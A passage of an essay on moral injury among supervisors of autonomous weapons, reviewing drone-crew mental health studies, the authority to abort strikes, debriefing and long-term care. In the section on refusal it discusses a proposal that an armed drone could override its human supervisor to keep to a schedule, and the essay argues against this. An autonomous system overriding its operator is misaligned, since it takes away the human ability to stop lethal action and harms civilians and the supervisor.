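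Alexander's evidence on attachment to robots comes from anecdotal observations. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned destroyed ones and asked for the same robot back after repair. In rare cases, soldiers risked their lives to protect one. These robots protected their teams from bombs. The anecdotes show that soldiers can grieve for a machine, but not that they would feel guilty if it killed a child. Alexander also cites work by Victoria Groom and colleagues, which suggests that people may experience a robot they steer as part of themselves but respond to an autonomous one more as they would to another person. If an autonomous robot killed someone, its operator might therefore feel more like the killer's commander than like the killer.

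The third ground is *moral luck*, the idea that people can properly be judged for things partly beyond their control. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel terrible, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. Alexander expects an operator whose weapon kills unlawfully to feel the same way. This too is a philosophical argument rather than data, but it fits ordinary experience well. It also explains why an official finding that the supervisor did nothing wrong might bring little relief.

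In the delivery-drone experiment and the medical one by Van den Bosch and colleagues, people felt less responsibility or strain when software left them little to decide, which is slight evidence that supervisors are less at risk of moral injury. But nobody died in either experiment, and people who feel less responsible at the time may still feel guilty years later. Alexander has shown that supervisors could suffer moral injury, but not how many would, or whether they would suffer more than soldiers who do the killing themselves.

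### What studies of drone crews have found

The closest evidence, from crews of remotely piloted aircraft, is mixed. Alexander cites an American comparison by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. *Cry in the sky* (2021) concluded that drone staff are more likely to have PTSD, exhaustion and burnout, but it was a non-systematic review, so the choice of studies may have affected the result.

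Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV* ("Invisible wounds after drone battles") describes a newer British review of 14 studies from five countries. Between 25% and 37% of drone personnel had severe emotional exhaustion, and 13% to 16% had psychological distress. In the two studies that asked about suicidal thoughts, 4.4% and 8% reported them. Long hours, staff shortages and broken sleep contributed, so some of this harm has little to do with killing. But the researchers also attributed the emotional burden to watching violence, making high-risk decisions and being responsible for the results.

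Other groups seem to have coped better. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, tested 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis, though a few operators could still have been badly affected. Surveys may also miss cases, because operators can be reluctant to admit to problems for fear of losing their jobs, as DefenseScoop (2025) noted.

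Ukrainian pilots describe both distance and closeness. Dmytro Havinskyi said in the Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'* that the video feed works like a filter, but that something still lingers. Another former pilot, who believes he killed around 130 people, found the work easier than infantry service. No representative study of Ukraine's crews of small first-person-view drones exists yet, according to Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”* ("The 'torn sky' syndrome").

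These studies mostly measure exhaustion, distress and PTSD, not moral injury, and the crews in them made the strike decisions themselves. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon would make fewer decisions but would still watch the results and answer for them. Supervisors may be worst off when they watch an attack they cannot stop and are blamed for it anyway, because this combines helplessness with the betrayal that Shay described.

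Better data may arrive soon. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study drone pilots and the analysts who examine their images, and to compare them with conventional aircrew. The study must cover moral injury and is due in December 2026, according to Military Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). IMEG, a group of medical experts that advises the British government, has recommended following drone teams over time to learn how killing affects their mental health.

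### Training and the authority to refuse

Hurley, an American fighter pilot, warns that giving the wrong tasks to armed drones that fly with crewed aircraft can morally injure the person overseeing them. He wants planners to keep decisions whose effects go beyond the immediate fight, such as when an aircraft must reach its target. The operator would keep the authority to declare a target hostile and permit an attack. Hurley also wants crews to train with the drones in the air, because simulators leave out some surprises. Air Force officials have told Congress that training would be virtual, which could save on maintenance.

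Filler argues that commanders need similar knowledge, and that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. A commander who met this standard would have known about the shade in the quarry.

Hurley proposes that if planners keep control of the arrival time, the drone should be able to override its operator to stay on schedule. This could be dangerous, because a supervisor who tried to delay the drone for ten minutes while the families moved on might be overridden. The supervisor could still refuse permission to fire, but only if it had not already been given. Planners can reasonably set the timetable, but they should never be able to take away the supervisor's ability to stop the drone.

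Operators can stop some weapons in flight, although Filler calls this a fantasy. The operator in the test near Kyiv aborted a dive just before impact, and the quarry drone has a working link throughout its 25-minute flight. Filler does have a point about hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks.

Supervisors also need to know that they may use the command. In Gazeta's *Operador de drone militar sofre tanto quanto quem mata de perto*, Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force (RAF) chaplain, describes a crew over Afghanistan that had held fire four times because civilians were near the man they were targeting. On the fifth attempt, a supervisor ordered the strike, but the navigator saw a small child on the back of the man's bicycle and kept the pilot from firing. The man escaped that day, and the crew were relieved that they had not killed the child.

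Her refusal worked because the weapon needed the crew's cooperation. A drone also needs it in approval mode, but not in veto mode. An army could let anyone on the crew stop an attack, require a commander to look at the same picture before restarting it, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest stop that proves unnecessary. It should also count the refusals. If a unit has flown 500 armed missions without one, its crews may have been lucky enough never to need one, or they may be afraid to speak up.

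Practising refusal in training can make it easier. Alexander recommends building moral dilemmas into exercises and discussing them within units. The University of Portsmouth, where Lee is a professor, reports that RAF drone pilots now receive mandatory ethics training that he designed. It does not report whether the training has changed the pilots' decisions.

### Debriefing and care

Pilots review their mistakes in a fixed order, which Hurley would also use for AI systems. They ask whether they perceived the situation correctly, then whether they reasoned well, and finally whether they carried out the decision properly. Reviewing the quarry strike in this order would show that the supervisor's first problem was that the families were hard to see in the picture, which a debriefing that began with the approval might miss.

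An accurate account is fairer to the supervisor and may also help them live with what happened. But the debriefing should not try to talk them out of their regret. The philosopher David Sussman, whom Alexander quotes, thinks Williams's driver should resist other people's attempts to excuse him, even though they are right to try. A supervisor may need to talk about the dead long after accepting that the camera was at fault.

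Supervisors are unlikely to talk freely if what they say can be used in an investigation or recorded in their personnel file. The army should therefore keep care separate from both. The US Air Force already places mental health staff and chaplains in its units, and Alexander suggests this as a model for supporting people who supervise autonomous weapons. He also wants chaplains and clinicians to help shape policy on the weapons, so that their involvement begins before something goes wrong.

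Filler worries that removing the psychological burden of killing would also remove a restraint on violence, since moral injury shows that people still take killing seriously. This concern supports giving people time to deliberate before a strike, but it is a poor reason to withhold help afterwards.

Care also has to be long-term. Lee told the Kyiv Independent that trauma can surface in drone pilots years later, and by then many will have left the service. The army should keep the log at least that long, because a former supervisor may need to know whether anyone could have seen the families in the shade.
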